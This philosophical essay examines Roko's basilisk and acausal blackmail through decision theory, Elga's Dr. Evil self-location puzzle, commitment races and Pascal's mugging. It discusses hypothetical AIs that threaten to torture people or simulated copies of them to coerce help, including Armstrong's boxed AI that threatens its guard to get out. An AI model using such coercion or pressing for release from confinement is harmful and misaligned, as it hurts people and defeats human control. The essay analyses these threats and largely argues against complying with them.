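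I doubt anyone can prove *d* is exactly zero. Humans will design the first superintelligences, or at least the systems that design them, so there could be some faint correlation between what people find persuasive and what an AI does. But a correlation that faint could be positive or negative. For all anyone knows, worlds in which frightened people comply are slightly more likely to contain bluffers. The threat works only if *d* is positive, and nobody has given a good reason to think it is.

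*Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, the most thorough recent defence of the threat, suggests two ways to help the AI. The first is to punish people only in a few randomly selected worlds. Punishing in one world out of 1,000 would reduce the AI's expected loss from punishing by a factor of 1,000. But a target who understood this policy would face only a 1 in 1,000 chance of punishment. If her response shrank in the same proportion, both sides of the inequality would shrink together and the AI would gain nothing. This works only if rare punishment frightens people almost as much as certain punishment. The target would also have to distinguish an AI that almost never punishes from one that never does, which is harder than distinguishing one that always punishes from one that never does.

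The essay also argues that a human needs to understand only the short argument for punishing her, not most of the superintelligence's mind, because the AI's decision would depend on the same argument. This claim has some merit. Raemon reports that the AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks most acausal trade would not involve detailed simulations, which take a lot of computation. Agents might instead rely on short proofs about what other agents would agree to.

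But a bluffer understands the argument for punishing people as well as a punisher does. They differ in whether they act on it, which depends on everything else they know, including any objections that humans haven't thought of. The essay considers an AI that runs through the argument in a sealed-off part of its mind and then ignores the result. Its answer is that under logical decision theory, if the AI can reject the argument, the human was mistaken to find it sound. That seems right, but it doesn't strengthen the threat, because the human can't tell whether she has made that mistake.

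The essay also reports an objection from LessWrong user Tailcalled, who doubts that a superintelligence would care about influencing the past. An AI that begins as a causal decision theorist might change itself to honour acausal deals, because being known for this could benefit it later. But it would have no reason to honour deals that began before the change, since the change can't affect them. The essay answers that AIs in many worlds might all do better if they jointly adopted a policy of honouring such deals. That answer would persuade an AI that already used a logical decision theory, but a causal decision theorist would see no reason to accept it.

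The person who started the LessWrong thread also recalled Yudkowsky suggesting that it could be rational to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with an AI from another universe that cared only about making paperclips. They worried that if cooperation was possible with so little knowledge, blackmail might be too.

In a prisoner's dilemma, both players want cooperation to work, so each has a reason to learn about the other and to make herself easy to predict. A blackmail victim, by contrast, would rather be unable to verify the threat, so she has no reason to investigate the blackmailer. In an older LessWrong discussion, someone suggested that the AI might have committed itself to punishing people who refused to check whether its threat was real. Another user asked how the target was supposed to know about that commitment. She would have to examine the AI to find out, but she has a reason to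 do so only if she already believes in the commitment.

Some other answers in the thread are weaker. One user imagined 10¹⁰⁰ possible minds on each side of an acausal bargain and concluded that the expected benefit of thinking about any one of them was practically zero. The worried user fairly objected that these minds are not all equally likely, and that an AI built on Earth would have far more reason to think about humans than a random alien would. Yudkowsky's objection does not depend on counting possible minds, so it would apply even if everyone knew that an AI would exist next year and want people's help. It might not apply to two superintelligences that could examine each other closely.

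### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

The other route depends on the target worrying that she may already be in the AI's power, so the AI does not have to influence someone who lived before it.

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil, a villain in an impregnable battlestation on the moon who is about to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him in a replica of the battlestation, and that the duplicate is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well. Otherwise it will torture him. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never sends false or misleading messages.

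The duplicate remembers the same childhood and feels just as sure of being the real Dr. Evil, so neither man can tell from his memories which one he is. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should therefore think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate, and should surrender to avoid the risk of being tortured himself, even if he doesn't care what happens to a duplicate.

Dr. Evil can reach this conclusion without an unusual decision theory, because if he is the duplicate, refusing to surrender will cause his own torture. The threat also works on a completely selfish person, whereas the prediction route may require the target to care about a copy that exists after her death.

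Elga defends a general principle he calls Indifference. If several people in the same possible world are in states that feel exactly alike, each should consider it equally likely that he is any one of them. The principle covers only how a person should divide his confidence among people he already believes exist. It does not make it as likely that he is a brain in a vat as that he is living a normal life, because those are two different ways the whole world might be.

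### A thousand copies

Suppose an AI has made 1,000 copies of a woman, each in exactly her present state, and will torture every copy that refuses to help it. Counting the original, she could be any of 1,001 people. By Elga's principle, the chance that she is a copy is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If helping the AI would lower her utility by 1 and being tortured would lower it by 1,000, refusing lowers her expected utility by about 999, so she should help.

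This calculation assumes she is certain that the copies exist. If she thinks there is only a one-in-a-million chance that the AI has made them and will carry out its threat, her chance of being one of the threatened copies is 0.999 in a million. The expected loss from refusing is then about 0.001 units, far less than the loss from helping.

Adding more copies makes little difference as long as she is unsure whether any exist. A single copy would give her a one in two million chance of being under threat, and a billion copies would bring this close to one in a million, but never above it. Going from one copy to any larger number can therefore at most double her risk.

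*Is acausal extortion possible?* tries to avoid this limit by assuming the many-worlds interpretation, which Roko also relied on. On this interpretation, all branches are parts of one reality, so the target no longer has to wonder whether the alien exists somewhere. Suppose there are a trillion equally weighted branches, each with one original, and an alien in one of them makes a quadrillion copies. If every person counts equally, copies outnumber originals by 1,000 to 1.

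But she could divide her confidence equally among the branches first, and then among the people in each branch. Her chance of being in the alien's branch would then be about one in a trillion, however many copies it contained. A LessWrong moderator replying to *Is acausal extortion possible?* takes roughly this view, saying that something that happens in a tiny fraction of reality isn't very relevant to anyone's decisions. The many-worlds version of the threat therefore depends heavily on a disputed way of counting copies.

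Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all in the same state as his own, and arranging to torture any that surrendered. He would then think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to give in. The Philosophy Defense Force could respond with thousands of duplicates, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga disliked the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race", but he did not think this refuted his principle.

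### Whether the copies have to count equally

Elga supports Indifference with another story. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep and toss a coin with a 10% chance of landing heads. Al and the duplicate wake up in states that feel identical. Elga argues that each should divide his confidence like this:

| | He is Al | He is the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

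Al should give heads a probability of 10%, and finding out that he was Al should not change this, because the coin had nothing to do with the duplication. More controversially, Elga thinks Al should still give heads a probability of 10% if he found out that either he was Al and the coin had landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it had landed tails. This can be true only if being Al with tails is exactly as likely as being the duplicate with tails. Similar reasoning gives the same result for heads, so Al must be equally likely to be either person.

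To defend the controversial claim, Elga imagines that the researchers let only Al wake up if the coin lands heads, and only the duplicate if it lands tails. Elga says that whoever wakes up has learned nothing about the coin, since someone was going to wake up feeling just like this either way.

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (Azhar, Guth and Namjoo, 2021) argues that this reasoning is circular. The person who wakes up has learned that he is Al if the coin landed heads and the duplicate if it landed tails, so his opinion about who he is should affect his opinion about the coin. Suppose he starts out 90% confident that he is Al. He should give "Al and heads" a weight of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "the duplicate and tails" a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The two are equally likely, so his confidence in heads should rise from 10% to 50%. It stays at 10% only if he began by thinking he was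 equally likely to be either person, and that equal likelihood is what Elga set out to prove.

Elga told them by email that the argument would not be circular if one accepted his claim about the coin as a premise. They do not find the claim convincing on its own, but they think Indifference is reasonable when someone has no evidence either way. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his evil plans.

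Other philosophers reject the principle itself. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) argues that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A coin with a known bias involves risk, so it makes sense to give heads a precise probability. Al's question about who he is involves uncertainty, and having no idea of the answer doesn't give him a reason to say 50%. On this view, Al might do better to consider a range of probabilities. Weatherson also argues that indifference principles tend to produce incoherent results in paradoxical cases.

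Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, goes further and argues that reason does not require any particular division of probability. When someone wakes up without knowing the time, a physical process has determined when she woke, and she can try to estimate how it works. But no process placed a person into either Dr. Evil or his duplicate, so a complete description of both men leaves no physical facts for a probability to reflect. Adlam thinks betting on such a probability expresses the bettor's goals. Someone who wants as many copies as possible to avoid torture might act as if she were probably a copy, while someone who cares only about what the original achieves might not.

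I find the objections to Elga's proof convincing, but they offer only limited protection against the threat. A person can reject Indifference and still be unsure whether she is the original or a copy. If she were certain that copies of her existed and would suffer for refusing, even a 10% chance of being one would be a good reason to give in. She has a much stronger defense if she doubts that the AI would make or torture the copies.

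### Why a threat to make copies still needs follow-through

Dr. Evil doesn't have to consider this because Elga stipulates that the Philosophy Defense Force never misleads anyone. Without that assumption, he could ask why the philosophers would torture the duplicate after the deadline, since the torture would not stop him from destroying the Earth. He could also ask whether they had made a duplicate at all.

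An AI that threatens to make copies has the same two opportunities to bluff. If it never makes any, the target is the original and is in no danger. If it does make them, it can still decide not to torture the ones that refuse. The target can't learn which policy the AI will follow by reflecting on who she might be, because she would have the same thoughts and memories in every case. Her doubts about her identity may raise *q*, the chance that she gives in, but they don't raise *d*.

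The inequality still applies, but *c* now includes the resources needed to make the copies. *V* still comes only from the original, because a copy's simulated donations don't help anyone build an AI. With the numbers used earlier, torturing 1,000 copies at 10 units each would use 10,000 units, or 9,000 in expectation given a 90% chance of having to do it. Even if a bluffer would get no compliance, a real threat would gain the AI only 100. Simulations that used fewer resources would improve the AI's position, but it would still need a target who could tell whether it was bluffing.

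An AI would have a reason to run some simulations. For instance, the predictor in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem needs to simulate the chooser to find out what they will do. The basilisk would already know what the original person had done, so it would learn nothing it needed from torturing a copy.

A threat from an AI that already exists is different. In Stuart Armstrong's thought experiment, an AI confined to a computer tells its human guard that it will create millions of copies of him, all in his present situation, and torture those that refuse to let it out. The guard receives a message and knows what the AI wants. He may be able to check how much computing power it has, and he can switch it off. He still has to decide whether it is bluffing, but he has evidence to work with.

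The alien in *Is acausal extortion possible?* provides no such evidence. The user who proposed it thought an alien would be easier for a human to model than a superintelligence, since its mind might be no more complex than ours. One reply pointed out that people know nothing about aliens and find even other humans hard to predict. The user conceded that the target would have to model what the alien saw as well as what it thought.

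According to another commenter, the threat makes sense only if the target has already thought of the alien in enough detail to know its values, and has considered that it might copy her and torture the copies if they don't serve those values. She must also understand that it expects her to obey because she can't tell whether she is a copy. Roko's AI makes an obvious demand, which is to help build it, but the alien could want anything. The user who feared it suggested that it might care whether someone ordered chocolate or vanilla ice cream, because of some distant chain of consequences.

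The commenter asked how this could be blackmail if the victim didn't know what the blackmailer wanted. The user replied that the demand didn't matter, because just understanding how such threats work might make a person a target. But if she can't tell which flavour the alien wants, its threat makes her no more likely to order that one. The alien would be using resources to torture her copies for failing to follow an instruction it had no way of giving her.

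## Whether a rational agent gives in to such threats

If the target did know what the punisher wanted, and was sure that it would follow through, she would not need an unusual decision theory to give in. When Alice leaves money for Bob, she acts before he can punish her, and her payment causes him not to. Even a causal decision theorist in her position would therefore pay, and only Bob needs a logical decision theory.

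The people who developed logical decision theories think Alice should refuse. If they are right, the reasoning that might lead an AI to carry out such a threat would also lead its victims to ignore it.

### Mechanical blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for refusal with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim. She has written a program that will publish it online, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program herself once it is running, so she starts it only if she predicts, with perfect accuracy, that the victim will pay. When the program starts, the victim gets a letter.

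| Victim's response to a letter | Cost once the letter has arrived | Does the blackmailer run the program? | Overall cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | Yes | $1,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | No | $0 |

Under causal decision theory, the victim should pay once the letter has arrived, because the program is already running and losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The same is true under evidential decision theory. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows she can safely blackmail followers of either theory.

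A victim who follows functional decision theory treats her decision as the output of a procedure, which the blackmailer has already predicted. If the output is to refuse, the blackmailer won't run the program, since running it would ruin the blackmailer and earn her nothing. The victim therefore loses nothing by refusing, so she refuses.

It is odd to reason, with the letter in hand, that refusing means the letter never came. The argument is easier to follow if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Someone who always refuses then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000. At an error rate of 0.11% she would lose $1,100, so functional decision theory tells her to pay. (The paper prints this rate as 0.011%, evidently a misplaced decimal point.)

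So the theory recommends paying whenever the blackmailer's error rate is higher than the demand divided by the threatened harm. If the harm were $1 billion, an error rate just above one in a million would be enough. This is a weakness when the threat is torture, but the example assumes that the blackmailer can't bluff, because her program runs by itself. An AI that had wrongly expected someone to give in could choose not to punish them.

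*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates a further weakness of evidential decision theory with an AI that invests in the stock market. There is a 0.4% chance that a scandal will cost the AI $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the AI finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message asking for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. Once the AI receives the message, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so an evidential reasoner pays. An AI that pays loses about $100.2 million on average, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million. The researcher isn't making a threat, since he has no power over the scandal. Causal and functional reasoners both ignore him.

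### Retro-blackmail

A causal decision theorist can see that it would be useful to be someone who refuses. She would pay for a binding commitment to refuse mechanical blackmail if she could make it before the blackmailer makes his prediction. Soares and Fallenstein show that this remedy doesn't always work.

In the retro-blackmail problem, a researcher can release a computer virus that will cost him and a wealthy AI $150 million each unless the AI pays him $100 million. He will release it only if he is confident that the AI will pay, and he bases his prediction on a copy of the AI's original source code. After he obtains the copy, but before he decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it can never pay.

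An AI that follows causal decision theory turns down the chance to rewrite itself, because doing so can't change the old code that the researcher already has. If he predicts from that code that the AI will refuse to pay, it is safe anyway. If he predicts that it will pay, he will release the virus, and the AI would rather be able to pay $100 million than lose $150 million. It might even spend $49 million to avoid being rewritten. The researcher can work this out from the old code, so he releases the virus.

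The AI could have made the same commitment earlier, before anyone had its code, but by its own reasoning a commitment protects it only from predictions that begin afterwards. A logical decision theorist sees no such limit, because the version of the AI that the researcher is studying will consider the same rewriting for the same reasons and reach the same conclusion. If the AI commits itself to refusing, an accurate prediction made from the old code will already include that decision.

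Soares and Fallenstein explain the difference by two changes to causal decision theory. In the first, the agent chooses a policy, a complete plan for what to do after each possible observation, instead of choosing an act after it has made the observation. This change is enough to make an agent refuse ordinary blackmail. To refuse retro-blackmail, the agent needs the second change as well: it must treat its decision as determining what an accurate predictor of its code would have concluded.

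Some people who fear the basilisk think it is too late for them to refuse, because they have already thought about it or wavered. That worry resembles the causal AI's reasoning. On the logical view, an accurate predictor would have foreseen both the wavering and the refusal that followed it.

### The cost of refusing a real threat

Many philosophers find this advice absurd. Schwarz imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin him if it came out, and a blackmailer who will stay quiet for one payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and the victim is certain he will never face a similar choice again. Under functional decision theory, he should refuse to pay and accept ruin, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He accepts that neither side can prove its case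 from premises the other shares.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). Someone must choose between two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the chooser to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because she expected the chooser to take the right box. If she had expected the opposite, she would have left the left box empty. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. Under functional decision theory, the chooser should take the left box despite the bomb. MacAskill thinks any reasonable theory should recommend the act with the better outcome when people know for certain what each act will bring.

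Abram Demski, a researcher who works on logical decision theories, replied that a decision problem should include an account of how people come to face it. Almost everyone who would take the left box finds no bomb there and saves $100, while one in a trillion trillion burns to death. Before the prediction is made, taking the left box is therefore an excellent policy for anyone who values their life at less than about $10²⁶. This explains the theory's answer, but someone who can see the bomb may fairly ask why she should care about odds that no longer apply to her.

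MacAskill judges acts and dispositions separately. He thinks the right act is to pay once the threat has arrived, but that it may still be right to become the sort of person who refuses, if other people can tell. Schwarz reaches the same result by giving a causal reasoner some pride. If the victim would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit, he will prefer to refuse, and blackmailers will leave him alone.

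All of them can therefore accept that a known refuser attracts fewer threats. They disagree about whether a refuser who is threatened anyway should give in. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) describes that debate as an impasse, and its title suggests a way out.

Another of MacAskill's objections is more damaging to the claim that refusal removes the motive to threaten. Most predictors don't run a decision procedure like the chooser's. One might know only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. Functional decision theory treats such a link as a statistical correlation, like the one between smoking and the lesion. A blackmailer who targets everyone from a town where most people pay won't be deterred by one resident's private decision to refuse, so the theory may require that resident to pay.

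No one has proved that logical decision theories are immune to blackmail. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they don't know whether their theory is the best one, or even how to define "best" formally. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that these theories lack a good account of impossible suppositions, as Schwarz complained. Without one, nobody can work out in general what the theories recommend, and the evidence that they resist blackmail comes from examples simple enough to solve by hand.

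### Threateners who commit first

A policy of refusal deters only a threatener who takes it into account. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, worries about agents that commit themselves before taking such policies into account. He compares them to players in a game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both drivers do this at once, they crash.

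Kokotajlo argues that an agent that looks only at the consequences of its options, and not at how those options came about, is both a bully and a coward. It will threaten anyone who might give in, and it gives in to credible threats itself. When two such agents meet, each does better by committing before it learns of the other's commitment. They would do better collectively if both thought for longer, but each has an incentive to hurry.

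An AI might commit itself more effectively than a person, since it could change its own code. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to punish bullies severely, but use slightly different formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each counts the other's demand as bullying, and they are locked into war. He contrasts this with a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily couldn't commit herself to doing it. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem, but he thinks the stakes justify much more work on them.

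"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, not to dates. A person who lives decades before an AI still moves second if she imagines its commitment and adjusts her behaviour to it. She moves first if she decides to ignore threats without trying to work out what the AI has committed to. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's advice, in his 2010 reply to Roko, not to think about distant blackmailers in detail.

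Yudkowsky's answer to commitment races uses the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide $10, and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose she thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer has committed himself to demanding $6. Yudkowsky would have her accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer then gets just under 5/6 × $6 = $5 on average, so he has gained nothing by demanding more. The same method works for larger demands:

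| Proposer demands | She accepts just under | Proposer's average | Her average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always accepts | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The averages for demands above $5 are upper limits. The responder's decision depends only on the size of the proposer's demand, not on when he committed to it.

*Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on LessWrong, explains why she doesn't reject every offer below $5. If everyone did that, two people whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would both leave with nothing. The compromise still wastes some money, since the players average about $8.33 between them instead of $10 when the proposer demands $6. The page also says that nobody has derived this strategy from a more basic theory, and the strategy doesn't define what a fair share is.

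The same arithmetic applies to threats. In the earlier notation, a target who gives in with probability *p* makes the threat worth *pV* − (1 − *p*)*c* to the blackmailer, which is negative whenever *p* is below *c*/(*V* + *c*). In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer stands to gain $1,000 and lose $1,000,000, so a victim known to refuse just one time in 500 would make the scheme unprofitable. Deterring the AI in the earlier example would take a refusal rate of more than 99%, because its loss from punishing is only a hundredth of its gain from compliance. A bluffer loses nothing when its threat fails, so it can expect to gain unless the target always refuses.

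Not everyone thinks this solves the problem. Wei Dai has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009 without much progress, and doesn't know how to extend Yudkowsky's answer beyond a particular game. Yudkowsky agrees there is a basic structural problem he can't resolve. Kokotajlo points out that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats but can still suffer from them if it meets another agent that has already committed to punishing refusal.

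*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that an AI could resist acausal influence by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. Less than a week later, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now hopes only that the proposal would stop small disagreements from escalating into disaster. This makes it hard to be confident that superintelligences would never threaten each other. It is weaker evidence that one could gain by threatening a human, who can't verify its commitments anyway.

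### Telling a threat from an offer

In the same 2010 reply, Yudkowsky proposed the rule that an agent should take part in every beneficial acausal trade and ignore all acausal blackmail. He thought the rule was obviously right, although he admitted that nobody could yet prove it formally. To follow it, an agent must be able to tell trade from blackmail.

The simplest way to tell a threat from an offer is to compare the proposal with what would happen if the other party did nothing. An offer makes the target better off than that, and a threat makes her worse off. But doing nothing is not always the right baseline. *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the example of a bystander who will pull a drowning child out of a pond only for $1,000. He is threatening to do nothing, yet it feels like blackmail because he ought to save the child. When firefighters go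 on strike, the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering people because they disagree about what the firefighters owe the public.

Another LessWrong user suggested distinguishing extortion from trade by asking whether the target would be better off if everyone knew she never paid. Suppose her neighbour offers to turn his loud music down for $10. If he plays it because he enjoys it, he is offering a trade, since he would keep playing it even if he knew she never paid. He is extorting her if he plays it only to collect the money, because he would then have no reason to play it if he knew she would refuse.

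This test fits the decision theory well, but it doesn't always match moral judgement. If the bystander at the pond really would let the child drown, a reputation for never paying would lead to the child's death, so the test classifies his demand as a trade, however disgraceful it is. The target also has to know what the other party would have done if she had been certain to refuse. She can't learn this about a superintelligence that doesn't exist yet by asking around, as she could with a neighbour.

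Roko's AI is clearly making a threat, since it would have no reason to torture people if nobody ever responded to the threat. An AI that promised paradise only to its helpers would be harder to classify, because the answer depends on what it would otherwise have done. It is threatening a punishment if it would otherwise have given paradise to everyone, and offering a reward if it would otherwise have given paradise to nobody.

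An agent that chooses the best overall policy could try to do without the distinction and refuse whenever a policy of refusing would serve it better. It would then need to estimate how many threateners that policy would deter and how many would punish it anyway, a question that commitment races leave open.

### Acausal normalcy

Most of these examples involve one threatener and one target. In *Acausal normalcy*, Andrew Critch argues that this focus is mistaken, because if distant agents can influence each other by reasoning, there are probably a great many of them, and the norms they share matter more than any bargain between two of them. Critch, who has proved some theorems about whether acausal trade is feasible, believes that no powerful information hazard about it survives clear and careful thought.

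Critch expects agents to rely on simple principles that very different minds could all arrive at, such as respect for one another's boundaries. He thinks working out these principles is much like ordinary moral philosophy.

Under such norms, an agent that made threats would be violating a boundary while many other agents watched. One reader of the essay suggests that the cooperators would be those who honestly try to work out the norms and follow them, so anyone who tried to exploit the arrangement would be excluded. A threatener might then lose more in trade than it could extract from its victims. Giving in would also be a poor policy for the victims, because it would encourage others to make threats.

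There are several reasons to doubt this. Exclusion penalizes an agent only if it wants something from the others. People respect boundaries partly because violations bring retaliation, and humans might be unable to retaliate against a superintelligence. One commenter on Critch's essay compares humanity to explorers entering a jungle whose inhabitants may have settled norms among themselves, but norms that won't necessarily protect unprepared newcomers. Critch himself says that acausal normalcy does not solve the problem of surviving advanced AI.

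His view makes it less plausible that the universe is full of successful extortionists. But nobody has observed any of these agents, so it can't justify much confidence about how they would treat a particular human. For someone worried about the basilisk, it is mainly useful as a reminder of the many other AIs that might object to a cruel one's behaviour, which people who imagine a single cruel AI rarely consider.

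### What a human can do

Schwarz's victim should perhaps pay his dollar, because he knows who is blackmailing him, what they want and what will happen if he refuses. A person who has only imagined a punisher has received no letter and knows none of this. She can agree with Schwarz about real blackmail and still see no reason to give in, since she has no good evidence that anyone will punish her. If she sides with Yudkowsky and Soares, she also has their argument for refusing. She therefore does not need to settle the dispute before she gets on with her life.

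She also doesn't need to bind herself, as an AI might by rewriting its code. She only needs to do what she would have done if she had never heard of the threat. Her behaviour then doesn't depend on whether the AI would follow through, so by the earlier inequality the AI gains nothing by punishing her, however much it values her help. She can keep donating to AI research if she already had good reasons to, and she doesn't have to oppose it to resist the threat.

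Reading about logical decision theories does not make someone an agent that follows them. Kokotajlo once resolved to follow updateless decision theory from then on, and is now glad that he wasn't able to commit himself. Someone who donates out of fear during a bad week has not entered into a bargain, because she would have donated in response to a bluff too and is free to stop donating.

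## How a threat of vast suffering takes over an expected-value calculation

Someone can accept all this and still be troubled by the arithmetic, which follows a way of reasoning much older than AI. If there is any chance that refusing leads to torture on a vast scale, the expected harm seems larger than the cost of a donation, no matter how good the reasons are for thinking the threat is empty.

### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

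The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if they think God very unlikely to exist. The Philosophers' Magazine compares his wager to buying a lottery ticket. A small chance of a large enough prize can justify the ticket's price, and if the prize is infinite, the ticket's expected value is also infinite, no matter how small the chance of winning.

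Yudkowsky thought Pascal's wager was easy to answer. Every god has a possible rival, including one who admits only atheists to heaven, and infinite rewards are all the same size, so they can cancel out. In 2007 he proposed a version without infinities in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger claims that our universe is a computer simulation and that he has magic powers from outside it. He threatens to use them to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless he is given five dollars.

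The arrows are a compact way of writing enormous numbers:

- 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27.
- 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987.
- 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 threes in it.

Nobody could write out the stranger's number in ordinary digits. It has one more arrow than 3↑↑↑3, which already has far more digits than the known universe has atoms.

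Yudkowsky's puzzle depends on how we assign probabilities to strange claims. One standard proposal, a formal version of Occam's razor, gives a hypothesis a starting probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Describing magic powers takes a long program, so the stranger's story starts with a minute probability. But that part of the program is the same length whichever number he names. If another arrow takes eight bits to write, adding it divides the probability by 256, while the number of victims goes from about 7.6 trillion to a tower of 7.6 trillion threes. The expected number of deaths therefore grows with every arrow he adds.

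Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, but he couldn't identify the rule that made refusing correct. He was mainly worried about an AI that, rather than laugh at the threat as a person would, would do the calculation and act on the answer.

In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a reward instead of threatening him. He asks for Pascal's wallet and promises to bring back ten times its contents the next day. Pascal puts the chance of this at 1 in 1,000. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents, and Pascal sensibly replies that he is much less likely to see that much money.

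The mugger then claims to have magic powers, and asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal would give up one day for an expected 100, so he hands over the wallet. If he made a mistake, it was settling on a single probability before he heard the promise. When the mugger was offering money, Pascal had become less confident as the offer rose.

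*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, describes a mugging that needs no magic. A mugger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague, and that the brewery's vaccine laboratory will lose its electricity unless someone buys the mugger a £2 pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the rest of the story one in a million if the plague is real. About ten quadrillion people could live on Earth before it becomes uninhabitable, so a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving them is worth ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway, but the pint is still worth a tenth of a life.

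As Pascal leaves, the mugger warns him that the same reasoning applies without a mugger. Driving to one shop rather than another might cause a collision with a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Someone who bought the pint because of a minute chance has to weigh every such possibility, whether or not anyone mentions it. The basilisk also has no mugger, so a frightened reader has to supply both the threat and its probability.

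### Fanaticism and Dyson's Wager

Fanaticism has an exact definition in Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Take any probability ε above zero, however small, and any finite value *v*, however large. A theory is fanatical if there is always some finite value *V* large enough to make the first of these options better than the second:

- a chance ε of *V*, and otherwise nothing;
- *v* for certain.

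Maximising expected value is fanatical if there is no limit to how good outcomes can be. This means that a guaranteed outcome of value *v* is always worse than a tiny chance ε of some sufficiently good outcome. The better outcome's value, *V*, only has to be greater than *v*/ε. For example, if *v* is saving one life and ε is 1 in a billion, *V* has to be saving more than a billion lives.

Wilkinson illustrates the problem with a choice he calls Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson. A donor has $2,000. One charity would spend it on bednets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other researches computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, the research could allow infinitely many blissful lives. The chance that this donation makes the difference might be 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.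 On the usual calculation, the donor should still fund the research, even though the donation will almost certainly achieve nothing and the person the bednets would have saved will die.

Wilkinson admits that he finds the conclusion counterintuitive himself, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

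Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Someone who rejects fanaticism thinks some long shot is no better than some sure thing. But the total value of the world also depends on how well people lived in the Bronze Age Indus Valley, about which historians know little. Wilkinson shows that if her uncertainty about the Indus Valley is wide enough, including it in the total makes the long shot more likely than the sure thing to reach any given level of value. It would then be very hard to deny that the long shot is better. Yet she knows that if she spent years learning exactly how well those people lived, she would stop preferring the long shot, whatever she found.

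The argument requires a great deal of uncertainty. In Wilkinson's example the spread must be at least *v*/ε, so for odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ she would have to be unsure about the past by something like 10¹⁰⁰ lives. Nobody is that unsure about the Indus Valley, though Wilkinson thinks a rational person should allow some chance that distant parts of the universe contain very large amounts of value. The example still shows that a theory that rejects fanaticism in every possible case has some strange results.

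### The trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the drawbacks of each alternative. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as long but is 0.1% less likely to work. That looks like an excellent trade, and so does the next one on the same terms.

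| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 37% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

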